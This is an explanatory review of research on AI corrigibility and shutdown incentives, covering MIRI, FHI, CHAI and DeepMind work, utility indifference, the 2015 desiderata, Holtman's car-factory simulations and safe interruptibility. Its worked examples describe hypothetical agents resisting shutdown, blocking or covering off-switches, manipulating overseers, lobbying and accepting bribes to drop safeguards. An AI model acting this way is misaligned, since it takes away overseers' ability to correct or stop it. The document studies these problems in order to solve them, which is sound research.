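# Who wrote the papers on corrigibility and AI shutdown incentives, where they were published, and who built on them

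## The shutdown problem, the research groups and the places they publish

Corrigibility is an artificial agent's disposition to cooperate with its makers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. The shutdown problem is how to build an agent that has this disposition and still does its job well. A shutdown incentive is a reason for an agent to avoid being shut down or to bring it about. Many goals give an agent a reason to stay on, because it usually achieves nothing more once it is switched off. An agent has the opposite incentive when it would score better by getting itself switched off.

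People worried about switching off machines before anyone studied the problem mathematically. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with a 1951 radio address in which Alan Turing spoke of turning off a machine's power "at strategic moments". The paper then describes a dispute over whether a machine will resist being switched off only if somebody programs it to, as some commentators held. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that self-preservation is a useful step towards most goals, whether or not anyone programs it in. Stuart Russell illustrates this with the example of fetching coffee, which a machine can't do if it's dead.

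From about 2010, a small number of researchers tried to settle questions about AI shutdown with formal models. One proposal, utility indifference, adds a compensating amount to the agent's utility so that it gains nothing by influencing whether it is shut down. Another, safe interruptibility, requires that a learning agent not learn to avoid or seek interruptions. In the off-switch game, a robot can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. The power-seeking theorems are proofs that, under stated assumptions, most goals favour actions that keep many options open. Much of this work came from four research groups and people close to them.

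### Why an agent may gain by staying on

For example, a robot might deliver one parcel a minute and earn one point for each. At the end of each minute, a supervisor switches it off with probability 0.1, and once off, it earns nothing more. The robot can instead spend a minute covering the switch. It earns no points during that minute, but nobody can press the switch then or afterwards.

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, has standard terms for this setup. The usual textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The state is the agent's situation (switch exposed, switch covered, or off). The actions are delivering and covering. The reward is the number of points each step brings. The states, actions, rewards and probabilities of moving from one state to the next make up a Markov decision process,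 in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

A robot that runs forever would collect infinitely many points. Discounting keeps the total finite by multiplying a reward n steps ahead by γⁿ, where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, delivering parcels forever has a total value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If the switch stays exposed, the robot survives each minute with probability 0.9, and the value of delivering falls to 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3. Covering the switch first gives 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the policy with the most reward covers the switch.

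This calculation doesn't involve a survival instinct, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about rational agents in general. The result depends on the numbers. With γ = 0.5, leaving the switch exposed gives about 1.8 and covering it gives only 1, so the robot leaves it exposed and makes its deliveries. Covering the switch becomes the better choice when γ rises above roughly 0.76. If the robot lost a point for every minute of work, being off would be the best state available, and it would gain by getting the supervisor to press the switch.

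The robot in the example has full knowledge of the switch, whereas a learning agent has to discover it. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) explains how it might do so. Any action that prolongs a trial earns more reward, so the agent can learn to disable the switch or the operator. Pausing learning whenever someone presses the button may not help, since a trial that ends early still yields less total reward.

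The effect of interruptions on an agent also depends on how it learns. On-policy methods estimate the value of the behaviour the agent actually follows, including interruptions. If a supervisor keeps seizing the controls in one corridor and steering the robot back, an on-policy learner comes to rate that corridor as poor. Off-policy methods learn the value of one way of acting from data produced by another. The best known, Q-learning, updates its estimate for an action using the reward received plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state, whichever action the robot or its supervisor then takes. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, gives this as the reason Q-learning is safely interruptible when an interruption overrides the agent's action. The argument does not apply to an interruption that freezes the agent in place, as the parcel robot's switch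 does, because the lost reward is then in the data.

### Four research groups

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and by MIRI's own account the original goal was to hasten smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years Yudkowsky had concluded that aligning such a system with human values would be a problem, and most of the institute's research shifted to alignment. The institute took its present name in 2013 and spent the next five years mainly on foundational mathematics. It is funded by donations, including over $14.7 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. MIRI (2025) told its donors that technical research was its main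 focus until about 2022. It now campaigns against the race to superintelligence and keeps only a small amount of alignment research in house. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which together with the fundraiser roughly tripled its reserves.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford University's Faculty of Philosophy in 2005. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), an insider's history, attributes 60% of FHI's funding up to 2016 to the Oxford Martin School and the rest to the reinsurer Amlin and private donors. Open Philanthropy became the largest funder only afterwards, giving £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers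 in 2011 and 2012. Its members began publishing at AI conferences partly, Sandberg writes, because AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety. The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024, according to its closing statement.

Russell leads the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. It opened in August 2016 with a five-year grant of $5,555,550 from Open Philanthropy, according to the funder's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*. By June 2022 Open Philanthropy had given over $17.1 million, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. CHAI also lists the Future of Life Institute, the Leverhulme Trust and CITRIS, a University of California technology centre, as sponsors. CHAI is part of the Berkeley AI Research Lab, and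 its students published 32 papers in the year to April 2023, on subjects ranging from recommender systems to the game of Go. The centre is still active and invited about 250 people to a workshop in California in June 2026, according to its *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026).

DeepMind, unlike the other three, is a company, and it made its name in reinforcement learning. It started in London in 2010 and Google bought it in 2014, according to Partnership on AI's *DeepMind*; it later merged with the Google Brain team to form Google DeepMind. Google therefore pays for its safety research. In 2022 DeepMind had an Alignment Team and a Scalable Alignment Team, and the Alignment Team required an explanation of how each new project would reduce existential risk. These teams grew into the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, which a member said had somewhere between 30 and 50 people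 in 2024. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, describe it as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk. It now works mostly on language models, monitoring their written reasoning, limiting what their agents can do, and auditing them for sabotage.

The four groups are not fully separate, because researchers move between them. Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the off-switch paper and was one of CHAI's founding collaborators, later joined the leadership of DeepMind's safety team, as did Allan Dafoe, who had set up FHI's programme on AI governance. A citation from one group to another may therefore be little more than one colleague citing another.

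### What acceptance means

Preprint servers such as arXiv do not peer-review papers. Moderators check that a submission looks like scholarship and is in a suitable category, and posting it gives the authors a public date for their work. Any further review depends on where they submit the paper next.

A workshop is a short meeting attached to a conference. Its organisers recruit their own reviewers, often accept brief or unfinished papers, and commonly leave them out of the conference's proceedings so that authors can publish a fuller version elsewhere. Standards vary widely. CHAI, for example, selected posters for its own 2026 workshop from abstracts. When MIRI and FHI researchers released the paper that introduced corrigibility, MIRI's *New paper* announced that the AI and Ethics workshop at AAAI-2015 had accepted it. The workshop's organisers made that decision, not the main AAAI programme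 committee.

Publication lists can obscure the distinction between workshop and conference papers. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) lists "The Expertise Problem" under conference papers, with the label "NeurIPS 2022", but later congratulates its authors on an award for it at the NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop. It was therefore probably a workshop paper, not a main conference paper.

A conference's main track is its principal peer-reviewed programme. Several reviewers read each paper, a senior reviewer weighs their reports, and the largest conferences reject about three-quarters of submissions. A special track at the same conference has its own call for papers and often its own reviewers and criteria; AAAI has recently run one on AI alignment. Special-track papers usually appear in the same proceedings, so a citation alone does not show which track accepted them. Journals have no annual deadline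 and can demand several rounds of revision. Philosophers publish mostly in journals and machine-learning researchers mostly at conferences, so a paper can pass very demanding review at a philosophy journal and still be read by almost no one who trains agents.

| Conference | Scope | Who judges a main-track paper |
|---|---|---|
| AAAI | All of artificial intelligence; run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence | AI researchers of every kind |
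| IJCAI (International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence) | All of artificial intelligence | AI researchers of every kind |
| NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) | Machine learning | Machine-learning researchers, many in reinforcement learning |
| ICML (International Conference on Machine Learning) | Machine learning | Machine-learning researchers, many in reinforcement learning |
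| UAI (Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence) | Probabilistic reasoning and learning; much smaller | Technical specialists |
| AIES (AI, Ethics, and Society) | Ethics and social effects of AI | Computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists |
| AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) | Human-level and general AI; small | Researchers already committed to that subject |

Of the seven, a main-track paper at NeurIPS or ICML is the best evidence that shutdown research spread into reinforcement learning. UAI is respectable and technical, though FHI (2016) was promoting its own researcher's paper when it ranked UAI among the most prestigious machine learning conferences. AIES and AGI papers also go through real review, but their audiences were already interested in AI ethics or general intelligence.

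### Who counts as mainstream

Two tests can reasonably be used to decide whether a group belongs to mainstream reinforcement learning. A group passes the department test if its authors work in a computer science department or company laboratory with an established record in the field. The motive test also depends on why the group exists and who pays for it. It excludes safety organisations (groups founded or funded chiefly to reduce risks from advanced AI), company safety teams, and papers that a safety organisation paid for.

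*The Off-Switch Game* easily passes the department test. Its four authors list affiliations with Berkeley, OpenAI and the International Computer Science Institute, and one of them, Pieter Abbeel, is a leading figure in robot learning. The paper fails the motive test because three of the four were helping to start a safety organisation. In the year of the preprint, Open Philanthropy funded the launch of CHAI, with Russell as its head and Abbeel and Dragan among his named collaborators. The grant does not prove that safety money funded this paper. Russell also had about $280,000 from the US defence research agency DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust.

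The motive test is better for finding out whether the ideas spread. Under the department test, a donor could make shutdown research mainstream by endowing a centre at a good university. Open Philanthropy openly hoped for something like that, a well-funded academic centre that would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning. But the motive test counts some real successes as failures, because a reinforcement-learning researcher who becomes interested in shutdown and accepts a safety grant to study it is no longer classed as mainstream. The two tests disagree about CHAI and DeepMind's safety team, and in such cases both results are useful.

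The motive test is also harder to apply because FHI's large Open Philanthropy grants came after its 2016 paper on interruptible agents. Armstrong wrote that paper with Laurent Orseau of DeepMind while holding a fellowship named after the donor Alexander Tamas. He said at the time that there was "relatively little awareness of these problems in the wider machine learning community", which he attributed to the field being new.

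Citations show little more than awareness of earlier work, since a paper can cite the shutdown literature once in its introduction and never return to it. An extension proves or tests something new about an earlier paper's model. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) is a clear case. It adapts Orseau and Armstrong's formal definition, written for a single agent, to many agents learning side by side. *AI Safety Gridworlds* also qualifies because it tests safe interruptibility, although it describes its measure as "only an imperfect approximation" of the original definition.

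*The Off-Switch Game* is harder to classify. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues summarise MIRI's earlier result on the shutdown problem and call their own model similar in spirit, which is far more engagement than a passing citation. But they replace MIRI's model with a different one rather than developing it, so by the strict definition the paper is not an extension.

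## Utility indifference and the first corrigibility paper, 2010 to 2015

### Precursors at the AGI conference

Some of the earliest technical work on shutdown appeared at the AGI conference. Steve Omohundro, who ran Self-Aware Systems in California, presented "The Basic AI Drives" at the first one in 2008. He argued that AI systems would try to preserve themselves, and a similar argument applies to their goals. An agent with a utility function ranks outcomes by giving each one a number. If its makers replace that function, the agent will stop pursuing the outcomes it now ranks highest, so the replacement is a loss by its current function. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues add that this holds even when the agent knows its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

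Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring presented two companion papers at the 2011 conference in Mountain View, California. Orseau worked in Paris at INRA, the French agricultural research institute, and Ring at IDSIA, an AI laboratory near Lugano. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) started from AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, and let it modify its own code. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) also let the environment read and rewrite the code, which makes the agent mortal. They compared four kinds of agent and found that the reinforcement-learning agent, under reasonable circumstances, behaves just like an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact.

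The two papers won that year's Solomonoff AGI Theory Prize. Neither author worked for a safety organisation at the time, so the formal study of agents that protect themselves began at least partly outside MIRI and FHI. The result is about an ideal agent and doesn't show how strongly a trained system would protect itself.

At MIRI, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) used a model similar to Orseau and Ring's in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* to study an agent that changes its own code only when it can prove the change safe. At the 2016 conference, Everitt and colleagues (2016) showed in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of a modification and judges them by its current utility function. Such an agent won't damage its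 own goals by accident, but for the same reason it has an incentive to stop anyone else from changing them.

### Armstrong's report of 2010

Stuart Armstrong had already proposed a way to remove that incentive in *Utility indifference* (2010). He imagined an AI whose motives its makers don't fully understand, and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy it at the first hint of defection. A very capable AI would first take control of the explosives or the person. But if it valued its own destruction exactly as much as a successful defection, that step would gain it nothing, and the simplest plan would leave the detonator alone.

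Armstrong's method needs access to the AI's utility function, u, but no understanding of it. The makers choose an event with two outcomes, such as a quantum measurement, and arrange for one outcome to set off the explosives. They then compare possible worlds that share the same history up to the measurement. Suppose the worlds with an explosion have an average utility of 0 and the others an average of 10. The new utility function v adds the difference to every world with an explosion:

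v = u − (average with explosion) + (average without explosion)

Both sets of worlds now average 10, so the AI's expected score no longer depends on how likely the explosion is. Armstrong proved that an agent maximising v makes the same decisions before the event however likely the event is.

In a forum post, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong argued against the alternative of making the AI believe that the explosion could never happen, because an evolving superintelligence could work out that people had tampered with its beliefs and might change them back. He also saw problems with his own method. If the AI learns in advance that one outcome is impossible, the formula divides zero by zero, so he preferred a quantum measurement to an event the AI might predict. An AI that rewrites itself might also drop the adjustment or find a way round it. FHI issued the paper as its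 own Technical Report 2010-1, so it did not go through conference or journal review.

### The desiderata of 2015

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggested the word "corrigible" in May 2014 for an idea that MIRI was already discussing. *Corrigibility* followed that October. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, which supported the research, wrote it with Armstrong of FHI. It appeared in the proceedings of the AAAI workshops held in Austin, Texas, on 25 and 26 January 2015. Armstrong's own paper at the same AI and ethics workshop, *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015), showed that an agent still learning its values can have a motive to manipulate the people teaching it, and described an "indifferent" agent that has no such motive. *Corrigibility* adapts its compensation method from this work.

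Soares and colleagues considered two simpler approaches and rejected both. The first was to penalise the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button. They objected that the agent would still have an incentive to resist and would search for methods the penalty didn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The second was to leave the agent uncertain about its goal. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might not know whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

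They then narrowed the problem to an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers have a utility function N for normal work, which may contain mistakes, and a second function S that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them into one function U that meets five desiderata:

1. U gives the agent a reason to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no reason to prevent a press.
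3. U gives it no reason to press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
4. U gives it a reason to build other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises N.

In the model, the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The obvious way to combine the functions is to score the agent by N if nobody presses the button and by S if somebody does. This meets the first desideratum but can easily violate the next two.

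For example, suppose normal operation gives the agent a utility of 10 and shutdown gives it 0. The programmers will press the button with probability 0.5, and the agent can block it by giving up 1 unit of utility. If the agent leaves the button alone, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it blocks the button, it gets 10 − 1 = 9, so it does better by blocking.

Raising the score for shutdown to 20 creates the opposite problem. The agent now expects 15 if it leaves the button alone and 20 if it makes sure somebody presses it. Soares and colleagues thought this could be very dangerous, because an agent that couldn't reach its own button might deliberately do harm to get people to press it. A score of exactly 10 would work in this example until the agent's prospects changed. If it won the lottery, for instance, normal operation would become worth far more than 10, and the agent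 would again gain by blocking the button.

The compensation therefore has to follow the agent's own expectations. Soares and colleagues add a term f to the shutdown score, and f depends on the agent's first action, a. They require the two cases to have equal expected value:

E[N | no press; a] = E[S | press; a] + f(a)

Here E[N | no press; a] is the expected value of N if the agent takes action a and nobody presses the button. Rearranging gives the compensation:

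f(a) = E[N | no press; a] − E[S | press; a]

The first part of f compensates the agent for the normal work it loses, so it has no reason to prevent a press. The second part cancels whatever it expected to gain from shutdown, so it has no reason to cause one. In the example, f is 10 − 0 = 10. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0 + 10) = 10, while blocking it is still worth 9, so the agent gains nothing by blocking it.

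The same cancellation happens for any press probability p. The expected value of an action is (1 − p) × E[N | no press; a] plus p × (E[S | press; a] + f(a)), which always equals E[N | no press; a]. Soares and colleagues use this to prove that the agent won't accept any loss, however small, merely to change the chance of a press. The agent also shuts down properly after a press, because f is fixed by then and can't affect its last choice. Before the press, it acts exactly like an agent that maximises N and believes nobody will press the button.

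### Two failures

That last property breaks the design, as "Corrigibility" itself shows. In its example, an agent starts a construction project and writes software to control the heavy machinery. Making the machines obey a stop command would take a little extra effort, and an agent that acts as if nobody will ever press the button has no reason to make that effort.

Adding numbers to their example shows why even a large penalty doesn't help. Suppose the project is worth 10 if the machines ignore the stop command and 9.9 if they obey it. The shutdown function S gives −1,000 if the machines keep running after a press and 0 if they stop. If the agent builds disobedient machines, the compensation f is 10 − (−1,000) = 1,010, so a press leaves the agent with −1,000 + 1,010 = 10. If it builds obedient ones, f is 9.9 − 0 = 9.9, so a press leaves it with 0 + 9.9 = 9.9. The agent builds the disobedient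 machines because f cancels the penalty, so the design fails the fourth desideratum completely.

In the second failure, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it just watches. It could instead build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[N | no press] is 10, and the compensation makes a press worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm and expects 10, although the coin is no more likely to land heads than before.

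Soares and colleagues call this managing the news, a phrase from the philosopher David Lewis, who used it to criticise a theory of rational choice. It breaks the third desideratum, and the opposite case breaks the second. If a mechanism would press the button after heads, the agent has a reason to remove that mechanism. Similarly, an agent that expects people to shut it down after what it considers good news has a reason to change those people. An agent that can't reach its button could commit itself to behaving destructively whenever it is disappointed, so that somebody presses the button.

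They thought counterfactual reasoning might fix the second failure. The agent would consider what would happen if nobody pressed the button, instead of what it should expect upon learning that nobody had. The machinery problem looked harder to them. An agent that behaves exactly like a normal worker until the button is pressed can't also spend effort on being easy to stop, so the fourth and fifth desiderata conflict. They credited Armstrong's own version of indifference with avoiding the machinery failure, but said it still led agents to act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. No one had defined a safe shutdown, either. An agent in the middle of putting up a building could endanger people nearby by stopping all its machines at once, but if it took the building down first, it might keep running for days after the press.

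Stuart Russell was an early outside supporter. MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a proposal for $200,000 over two years, named him as principal investigator at Berkeley, with Patrick LaVictoire of MIRI giving 10% of his time. They wanted to extend the shutdown problem to agents that can observe only part of their environment and to agents that are themselves part of it, citing Orseau and Ring's early work on the latter. They also suggested that an agent unsure of what people want could treat a press of the shutdown button as evidence that its utility function was wrong. Russell's group later developed that idea in the off-switch game.

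### Repairs by Armstrong and O'Rourke

Most of the early fixes came from people already connected with MIRI or FHI. In a short note, *Indifference utility functions*, Armstrong changed the comparison inside the compensation term. He supposed that pressing the button has a small chance of having no effect. The agent's compensation then depends on the value of its old goal if someone presses the button and nothing changes, minus the value of the new goal if the change goes through.

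This fixes the coin example. If the arm presses the button only after tails, the old goal is worth 0 whenever the button is pressed, so the agent gets no bonus for bad luck. Building the arm and watching the coin are both worth 5, so the agent will prefer watching if building the arm lowers that value at all. But the result in the machinery example remains 10 against 9.9, because the new formula still compensates the agent for damage to its shutdown.

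Armstrong also worked with O'Rourke of the Australian National University on a more general treatment, *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017), which they released as a preprint. They also listed affiliations with FHI and MIRI. They describe five methods, using the example of a robot at a concert. The robot hands out wristbands at the door to guests who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. It gains a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband, and loses a point if it asks for identification or if a human check, done on 1% of guests, finds a mistake.

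The robot learns to give every guest a wristband, which earns it about 0.99 points per guest, compared with about 0.50 if it gives them only to guests who look old enough. One remedy is to reward drinks according to whether the guest would have had a wristband if the robot had checked every ID. The robot can't change that by what it does at the door, so it has no reason to hand out extra wristbands.

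Another of the methods is directly relevant to the shutdown problem. When the robot moves from the door to the bar, it receives a one-off extra reward equal to the most it could still have got under its old reward, minus what it expects to get under the new one. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot then acts optimally for the old reward until the change and for the new reward afterwards. The calculation starts from what has actually happened, so the robot can't erase earlier bad luck from its total by arranging a switch.

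The proof assumes that the agent has a correct model of the world. The arrangement is also unstable, because the agent would neither gain nor lose by deleting the compensating reward from its own program. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest leaving the agent a tiny share of the new reward, which would give it a slight reason to keep the compensating reward in place. They don't claim to have achieved corrigibility, which they think would require an agent that actively helps people improve its goals.

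Much depends on how an engineer sets the compensating reward. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017, published at AIES in 2018), Carey tried a simple version that rewards the agent for shutting down with the amount it would expect to receive once it had reached the button. The agent could still gain by avoiding the button, or by turning itself into an agent without one. Meanwhile, Orseau and Armstrong had adapted indifference to reinforcement learning in their work on safe interruptibility.

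### Holtman's car factory

The most ambitious repair came from Koen Holtman, a systems architect in Eindhoven who worked outside both institutes and describes his safety research as self-funded. In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a preprint that names no institution, he claims to meet all five desiderata and adds a sixth, that the agent should maintain the sensors and machinery it will need to carry out a shutdown.

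Holtman tested the design in a simulated car factory that runs for 25 steps. In each step the agent can build ten petrol cars, worth 2 points each, or ten electric cars, worth 1 point each. After the sixth step the public decides to end petrol production and presses a button. From then on, the agent loses 2 points for each new petrol car. The agent can give up one car per step to lobby for an earlier or a later press. Without compensation, it used whatever lobbying power it had to delay the press.

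Holtman's compensation is calculated when the button is pressed, from the state of the world at that moment. It equals what the agent could still earn under the old reward minus what it can earn under the new one. The 2015 formula was instead calculated from one step earlier, as if nobody had pressed the button. Holtman later attributed that formula's failure to this difference, because it used a conditional probability where the problem required a counterfactual. With the new term, the agent did not lobby at any of the five levels of lobbying power shown, and it switched to electric cars as soon as the public pressed the button.

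He also simulated the 2015 design with a version of the coin and the arm. A winning gamble doubles the agent's output for one step, and a losing one cuts it to zero and makes the arm press the button. The 2015 agent gambled even when its chance of winning was only 30%. Holtman's agent refused at 30% and 40%, so it no longer relied on a press to make up for a lost gamble. But it was willing to gamble at even odds and preferred to at better ones, and since building the arm took no resources, it built the arm too. Holtman acknowledges that this breaks the third desideratum. His solution is to make the arm take many resources to build, so that an agent with any better use for them won't build it.

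This qualification affects Holtman's claim to meet all the desiderata. He proves mathematically that the first and fifth are met under stated constraints. For the second and third, he relies on engineers making the button hard to press or disable, for example by having the agent stop when it no longer receives signed messages from a remote control centre. For the fourth, he proves that the agent will protect its own shutdown goal, and in his simulations an added penalty stops it from building an unstoppable petrol-car line. The penalty wouldn't apply to a subordinate agent that makes only engines, but Holtman expects advanced agents to prefer subordinates they can stop, because they may want to redirect those subordinates later.

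He acknowledges that no design can handle some cases. In one, an "Unstoppable Weasel" gets into the agent's computer and chews through the wiring. In another, a "Bribal Cat" offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its compensation term. In the simulation, the agent accepted a bribe of six cars and went back to lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 points for changing its own reward function, it held out until the offer reached 5,006 cars. But a large penalty might also lead an agent to devote a lot of resources to protecting its reward function from meteorites, or to hand over cars to anyone who made a barely credible threat.

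Holtman's follow-up paper, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020), replaces the button with a terminal through which people can change the agent's goal as often as they like. It combines a paper for that year's AGI conference with longer proofs. Each time someone uploads a new reward function, the design adjusts the agent's reward to balance the change. Between updates, the agent plans as though its present goal will last forever. Holtman makes more modest claims here, saying that the design will "partially, and sometimes fully" suppress the incentive to manipulate people. He also lists remaining dangers, such as an agent that takes the terminal apart for spare parts. He had also found a case in which an agent meets all six desiderata and still lobbies for other reasons.

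### How the field received Holtman's work

Yudkowsky came across the 2019 paper in an online discussion in 2021. He said that he hadn't looked at it yet, that he would be very surprised if it did what its abstract claimed, and that readers shouldn't accept such large claims without careful checking. Alex Turner, who proved several of the power-seeking theorems, read about six pages and raised a more specific objection. The abstract describes a safety layer for "arbitrarily advanced" agents. In Turner's view, the paper establishes a formal property of agents whose world model has an identifiable "button pressed" event, and nobody knew how to pick out such an event reliably inside an advanced AI.

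Holtman replied that the abstract restricts its claim to "non-hostile universes", and that he had used "corrigible" in the sense of the 2015 desiderata. His agent stops for any press of the button, even one by a falling rock, because he would rather put up with an accidental stop than trust a machine to tell whether a person had pressed it in an emergency.

Turner had a point about the abstract, which is worded more confidently than the paper's proofs and design arguments justify. But neither he nor Yudkowsky identified an error in the mathematics, and the paper corrects a specific mistake in the 2015 formula. When people later began to speak of "Holtman's neglected result", Holtman wrote that he couldn't entirely blame them for ignoring the 2019 paper, given its dense mathematics. He was "a bit more upset" about the neglect of two follow-ups he had written to be easier to read.

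Holtman blames part of that neglect on the 2015 paper's reputation. He argues that the paper proved that one approach fails, and that people who had only heard about it came to believe MIRI had proved corrigibility impossible. He thinks the technical side is mostly solved and that getting companies to use the methods is the larger problem. That view hasn't prevailed, and philosophers and university researchers have kept publishing new designs that they say meet the desiderata.

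## Safe interruptibility at DeepMind, Oxford and Lausanne, 2016 to 2021

Utility indifference deals with a single change of goal, but people may interrupt a reinforcement-learning agent many times while it is still learning, and every interruption affects the data it learns from. Laurent Orseau, who had moved to DeepMind since his early papers on self-modifying agents, worked on this problem with Stuart Armstrong, who listed both FHI and MIRI as his affiliations. *Safely Interruptible Agents* defines what it means for a learner to be unbiased by interruptions and proves that some algorithms meet this definition. UAI accepted the paper after peer review in May 2016 and published it that June, according to Oxford University's record of the paper.

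### How interruptions bias a learner

Their example is a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside and carry boxes in. Carrying matters more to the owners, so the robot earns 1 point for each box it carries and 0.6 for sorting. But it rains half the time, and when the robot is caught in the rain, somebody has to shut it down and carry it indoors, and the robot earns nothing.

Each attempt to carry a box then earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 points on average, even before counting the step of going outside, which earns no points. Sorting earns 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The reward function was correct and the owners only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the robot learns from their interventions as if they were part of the job.

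Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting interrupted runs from the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own, though a group in Lausanne later worked out a case in which it doesn't introduce one. Armstrong's earlier approach was to compensate the agent for interruptions. The 2016 paper instead has a substitute policy take over the agent's actions during an interruption, as if the agent had decided to behave differently for a while.

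### The interruption scheme

An interruption scheme has three parts:

- I gives the situations that call for an interruption, such as a robot reaching the edge of a cliff or an operator sending a stop signal.
- θ is the probability that the agent obeys when I calls for an interruption.
- π^INT is the substitute policy that the agent follows while it obeys, such as backing away from the cliff or standing still.

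If π is the agent's own policy, the probability that it takes action a in state s becomes:

θ × I(s) × π^INT(a|s) + (1 − θ × I(s)) × π(a|s)

So θ is the probability that the agent obeys a press of the button, not how often people press it. If θ is 0.9, the agent ignores one press in ten. This is awkward for a safety device, but the agent has to explore. If the substitute policy always took over at the cliff edge, the agent could never find out what its other actions do there, and it might never learn the best policy.

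Orseau and Armstrong therefore let θ start low and rise towards 1. In one version, an agent that has visited a state n times obeys with probability 1 − c′/√n and explores at random with probability c/√n, where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. With c′ = 1, it obeys 90% of the time after 100 visits and 99% after 10,000. A smaller c′ makes it more obedient from the start but slows its exploration.

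To try an action that the interruptions suppress, the agent has to ignore an interruption and explore in the same step. Each has a chance proportional to 1/√n, so the chance of both is proportional to 1/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the agent keeps trying every action however long it runs.

A policy is safely interruptible if, for every choice of I and π^INT, there is some sequence of θ rising to 1 under which the agent still learns to act optimally for a world without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong assess this by comparing, from each situation the interrupted agent reaches, the value of following its own policy without further interruptions with the value of the best possible policy. The gap between these values must shrink to zero, though a weaker version of the definition requires this only of the average gap over time.

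### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

A proof in the paper uses a world with two states, pictured here as a hall and a workshop. In the hall, the agent can stay for 0.9 points or move to the workshop for 1 point. In the workshop, it earns 1 point for each step it stays, but an interruption sends it back to the hall for 0 points. The discount factor γ is 0.5.

Without interruptions, going to the workshop and staying there is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, and staying in the hall is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If the agent obeys at least half the interruptions, the workshop plan is worth less than 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore learns to avoid them by staying in the hall, where nobody interrupts it, so it isn't safely interruptible.

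Q-learning avoids this because its update always uses the value of the best next action. It rates moving to the workshop at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 and staying in the hall at 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9. These ratings are the same for every θ, so the agent goes to the workshop despite the interruptions.

Sarsa, a standard on-policy method, uses the value of the next action the agent actually takes. If the agent obeys every interruption, being in the workshop is worth only 0 + 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9. The value Sarsa assigns to moving there is then 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 1.45, below the 1.8 for the hall. Orseau and Armstrong's remedy, Safe-Sarsa, changes one term. After an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. It then converges to the same values as Q-learning.

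The proofs depend on strong assumptions. They assume that the world has a finite number of states and bounded rewards, that the agent keeps a separate value for every state and action, and that its learning rate falls neither too fast nor too slowly. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. This requirement rules out irreversible events, so the theorems cover temporary interruptions but not the permanent shutdown in the 2015 corrigibility paper.

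Like the agent in that paper, a safely interruptible agent has no reason to keep its button working. Orseau and Armstrong leave a related problem open. An agent that knows it will be switched off at 2 a.m. every night ought to finish or secure its work beforehand. They think getting it to do so may need a completely different solution.

### An ideal agent that accepts interruption

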